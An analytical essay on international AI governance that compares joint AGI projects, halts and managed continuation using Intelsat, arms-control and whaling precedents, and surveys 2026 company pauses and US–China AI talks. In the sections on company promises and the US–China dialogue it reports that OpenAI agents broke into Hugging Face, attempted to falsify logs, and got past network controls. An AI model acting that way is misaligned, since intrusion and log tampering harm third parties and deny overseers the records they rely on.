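MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites from 1964. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, considers it a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat showed that many governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. But the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did Intelsat little harm, but a rival AGI project would destroy the monopoly that MacAskill's argument depends on.

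The project would therefore need a ban on AGI development outside it. Its members would have to close or absorb their national AGI programmes, and somebody would have to look for hidden ones. As in the 1946 plan, any national project would be a violation in itself. Harack and colleagues thought it was already possible to check that nobody misused the pooled resources, but those checks would not help the partners find a data centre that one of them had never contributed, let alone one in a country that had not joined. MacAskill wants the project to give outsiders reasons to cooperate, and a country that shares in the profits has less reason to build its own AGI. China would have to weigh those profits against depending on a group of democracies for the most important technology it uses.

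Sharing power among several governments is meant to make abuse less likely than it would be in a purely American project. Allocating votes in proportion to investment might defeat that aim, since the richest member could buy control. Theft is also a risk, so members could agree not to share everything. One suggestion is to encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and split them among the founders, so that no single government holds a complete copy. This would protect the finished model better than the methods used to build it, which staff would still remember when they returned home.

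MIRI's more basic objection is that if superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, it makes no difference whether one government builds it or twenty do. A supporter can reply that a monopoly is the best chance of stopping in time. But the members would have invested a fortune to reach AGI, and the people best qualified to say that it was too dangerous would be those employed to build it. The Atomic Development Authority would have had a milder version of this problem, because it could have supplied power and isotopes without using a bomb.

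### Which designs can serve either strategy

Many proposals for governing AI combine several institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that take functions from the IAEA, CERN, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four institutions, the last of which is an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

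Three designs can work for either a ban or controlled development with little change. An inspectorate can count idle chips under a ban or check licensed ones under controlled development, though licensing requires more inspectors with better qualifications. Two powers can inspect each other under either rule, but a ban lets them do so with less access to each other's facilities and code. A coalition of suppliers can stop selling chips or sell them only to registered sites. A treaty without inspectors can also contain either rule, but it would be a poor choice for AI because a state that cheated successfully might gain so much.

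The international owner is the exception because it exists to continue the work, although it needs a ban on national programmes to do so. A ban could use a more limited owner that stored surplus chips under international guard, as the Authority would have held uranium. This custodian would need engineers and guards but no researchers.

The choice also affects how easily states can change policy later. MIRI intends its halt to last only until development is safe. The same inspectors could then check that clusters follow a licence instead of checking that they are idle. They would need more staff and deeper access, but no new institution. Members of a joint project who wanted to switch to a halt would have to close a laboratory that employed their best scientists and had cost them a great deal of money.

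## Starting an agreement and keeping it in force

Rival states have usually moved in stages toward admitting inspectors. For AI, a plausible order is incident reporting, data exchange, trial inspections, registration and finally binding limits.

### From incident reports to binding limits

Incident reporting comes first because it requires states to reveal little and benefits both sides. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, eight months before they agreed on their first limits on missiles. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months. But the government receiving a report learns only what the sender chooses to tell it.

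In an exchange of data, each side lists what it has and the other compares the list with its own intelligence. In Wyoming in 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange figures on their chemical weapons and visit each other's sites, more than three years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the talks on that convention, several governments also held practice inspections at their own chemical plants, which helped them learn what an inspector needed to see and which secrets a company could keep covered. Nobody is accused of anything in a practice inspection, so a method that fails does no diplomatic damage.

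Registration makes the list mandatory, so a state that leaves anything off it violates the agreement. Binding limits come last because no one can enforce a limit without being able to count what it covers.

| Step | What it adds | Where the strategies differ | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Practice in sharing bad news | A halt should produce fewer incidents to report | Agreed, but without a definition or a starting date |
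| Exchange of data | A baseline | Hardly at all | Talks about testing methods, not about chips |
| Trial inspections | Methods that both sides have tried | Inspectors practise counting idle chips, or also reading code | None between states |
| Registration | A list that makes omissions illegal | A licence needs a description of the work | None between states |
| Binding limits | Something to enforce | No runs above the limit, or runs on conditions | None |

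The first four steps work for either strategy with minor changes, so two governments that disagree about whether AI development should stop could begin them and leave that question until the fifth step.

States have sometimes skipped steps. The two superpowers limited their missiles in 1972 without inspections, because satellites could count the silos. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention went straight to a binding ban they could not check, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. The order of the steps can also favour one side. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Similarly, a rival that knows less about the other's chips would gain most from an early exchange of data. Swapping the same kind of information on the same day reduces this problem.

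A more serious difficulty is that a limit can become outdated while states are still negotiating. Talks on the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons began in 1982, the parties signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a cap chosen at the start of three years of talks would permit the equivalent of 27 times as much compute by the end. Negotiators would do better to agree on who sets the cap and leave the number until last.

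### What the companies promised

Companies took the most concrete steps of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past its network controls, and the Associated Press reported that the company would pause training and testing of its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards. These halts cost money, but each company chose what to stop, judged its own compliance and would decide when to start again.

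In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to control the speed of development. Dario Amodei's September essay proposed a plan with three parts, which were embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between states. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only part it could carry out alone.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could still help international inspectors later, because a company that keeps auditable records of its training is easier to check.

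### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

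Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to set a threshold for informing the other country, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Congress had bills to require such reports but had not enacted any. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

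The channel for AI incidents will be hardest to use when it matters most. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Because an attacker would also claim it was an accident, the message would need supporting evidence, such as records of what the agent did. But according to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs, so the channel may need some verification of its own.

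On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the meeting, Trump called minimal safeguards a positive thing. Asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

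The next day Bessent was more specific, saying in an interview that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, since an officer who approves every recommendation within a second would still count as "involved".

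United Daily News reported that officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue itself for the 27th, apparently of November. No public account of its results seems to have appeared.

| Commitment | Promise | Who can check it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Some training and testing stops | The company | Nothing beyond lost trust |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None; employees ask governments to act | Nobody | Nothing |
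| Amodei's proposal | Anthropic, and later OpenAI, will admit evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the company lets them | No penalty |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | The auditor | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Regular talks | Both governments | The talks stop |
| Incident channel | Warnings of serious incidents | Each side's own intelligence | No published penalty |
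| Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in major military action | No published method | No published penalty |

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government wants to reduce accidents without giving up its lead. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent considers American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

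China presents itself as a supporter of international rules, but that does not mean it favours a halt. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published a call for greater caution on 30 November, and soon afterwards prominent Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred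 civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

These experts do not speak for the government, but their position is a form of managed continuation. Gong's compulsory reports would also provide China's half of what Triolo thinks the incident channel needs. Both governments therefore have some reason to take the first step, but neither shows interest in taking the last one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

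### Preparing before deciding

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments should prepare for a slowdown without first deciding that they want one. They think AI may soon do AI research without people, but they do not know how much this would speed up progress or whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They also fear that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

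One proposal for pacing would begin with a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI. This form of managed continuation would be hard to verify between states, because inspectors would have to find out what a laboratory's researchers and machines were working on.

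Fist and colleagues set five conditions for any measure taken now. It should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the use of existing AI as little as possible, and have only minor drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if the feared automation never arrives. It should not put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. They think developing verification technology faster meets these conditions because it would "enable agreements between mutually distrustful parties".

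The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let K be the cost of preparing, q the chance that governments will later want an agreement, and B the benefit of having verification ready when they do. Preparing is worthwhile if

q × B > K.

Even somebody who puts q at 10 per cent should pay up to a tenth of B. Waiting also risks a delay. If the instruments take five years, as Harack and colleagues estimated, governments that start only when warned, two years before the danger, will have them three years too late.

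Tools that make a good agreement possible also make it easier to impose a bad restriction, and conditions written by a think tank will not bind a later government. Fist and colleagues want both to extend the American lead over China and to keep the option of cooperating with it. A longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that fixes it in second place. China would also have little reason to trust instruments designed only by Americans. Joint trials would help, and both governments could hold them without committing to any limit.

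### How support fades and limits drift

A government that accepts the cost of a ban in the first year might not accept it later, even if the ban works. When a ban prevents every disaster, the public sees less and less evidence of the danger, while the benefits given up keep growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the banned technology would have added 1 per cent to economic output in the first year, 2 per cent in the second, and so on. By the tenth year the ban would cost 10 per cent of output annually, and the total loss would exceed half a year's output.

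Some bans get easier to keep as substitutes become available. Members of the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened its rules on ozone-damaging gases, partly because chemical companies had developed alternatives. Banning mirror bacteria sacrifices little as long as biologists can still make useful mirror molecules. Superintelligence is a harder case because the people who want it expect benefits, such as cures for most diseases, that they do not expect from existing AI.

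Under managed continuation, the people who profit from the work can press for more of it every year. In 1946 the whaling nations founded the International Whaling Commission to keep whaling within sustainable limits. The Commission set its Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales or six sei whales. Crews could keep killing the rarest species as long as the total stayed within the quota. Members with expensive fleets resisted the cuts their scientists advised, and any member could exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. The quota hardly changed as the stocks shrank, so it did more and more damage, much as a fixed compute cap becomes more permissive when methods improve. Soviet fleets also concealed the killing of about 180,000 whales between 1948 and 1973, and international observers started work only in 1972.

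Openly loosening a limit can have a similar effect. A licensing authority that raised its threshold by 20 per cent a year would double it in four years and multiply it by six in ten, though no single increase would look like abandoning the policy.

### Withdrawal, suspension and New START

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Governments would hesitate to sign without a right to leave, but three months is more than enough time for a large data centre to complete a forbidden training run. The notice period would protect the other parties only if inspectors and seals stayed in place until it ended.

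A state that leaves or cheats on a licensing system starts closer to its goal than it would under a ban, but its rivals also start closer to theirs.

Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped without either party formally withdrawing. The treaty entered into force in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The parties exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections annually. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

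The United States and Russia suspended inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it permitted. Russia refused to let inspections resume in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the treaty did not provide for, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

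New START expired on 5 February 2026. By then nobody had inspected a missile under it for almost six years, and each side had forgone roughly 100 inspections. In January 2025 the American government reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. Inspections could have reduced that doubt. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but he did not offer inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted.

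New START was a form of managed continuation, but a pandemic, a war or a suspension could have disrupted a ban just as easily. An AI agreement could rely more on remote instruments, which don't depend on inspectors getting visas. A government that suspends its participation could switch those off too, but the other parties would notice immediately. Restarting checks would be harder than with missiles, because after six years without them most of the chips on the register would be obsolete and inspectors would need a new baseline.

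### Who may end a halt

A temporary halt needs a condition for ending it and someone to decide when that condition is met. Without both, each party decides for itself when to resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. After preparing in secret, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices by early November. The company pauses of 2026 have the same weakness, although OpenAI named a condition.

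How long a treaty lasts depends heavily on whether it expires or continues when the parties cannot agree. Suppose two powers have agreed to a halt, and each has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue it in any given year. If the halt expires each year unless both renew it, it has an 81 per cent chance of surviving each year and a 12 per cent chance (0.81¹⁰) of lasting ten years. If it continues unless both agree to end it, it has only a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. These figures assume that the two governments decide independently. In practice the same breakthrough or accident would influence both, but the choice of default would still matter a great deal.

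Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would presumably both have to agree that development had become safe. "Safe" is a poor condition because nobody has a test for it. Negotiators could choose something easier to check, such as a required score on agreed tests, but a state eager to resume would have reason to favour an easy test.

A halt may continue even after scientists meet a condition for ending it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and planned to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe quotas, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But members could not agree on how to inspect the whaling fleets, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were. The moratorium's opponents never had the three-quarters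 of votes needed to lift it. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.
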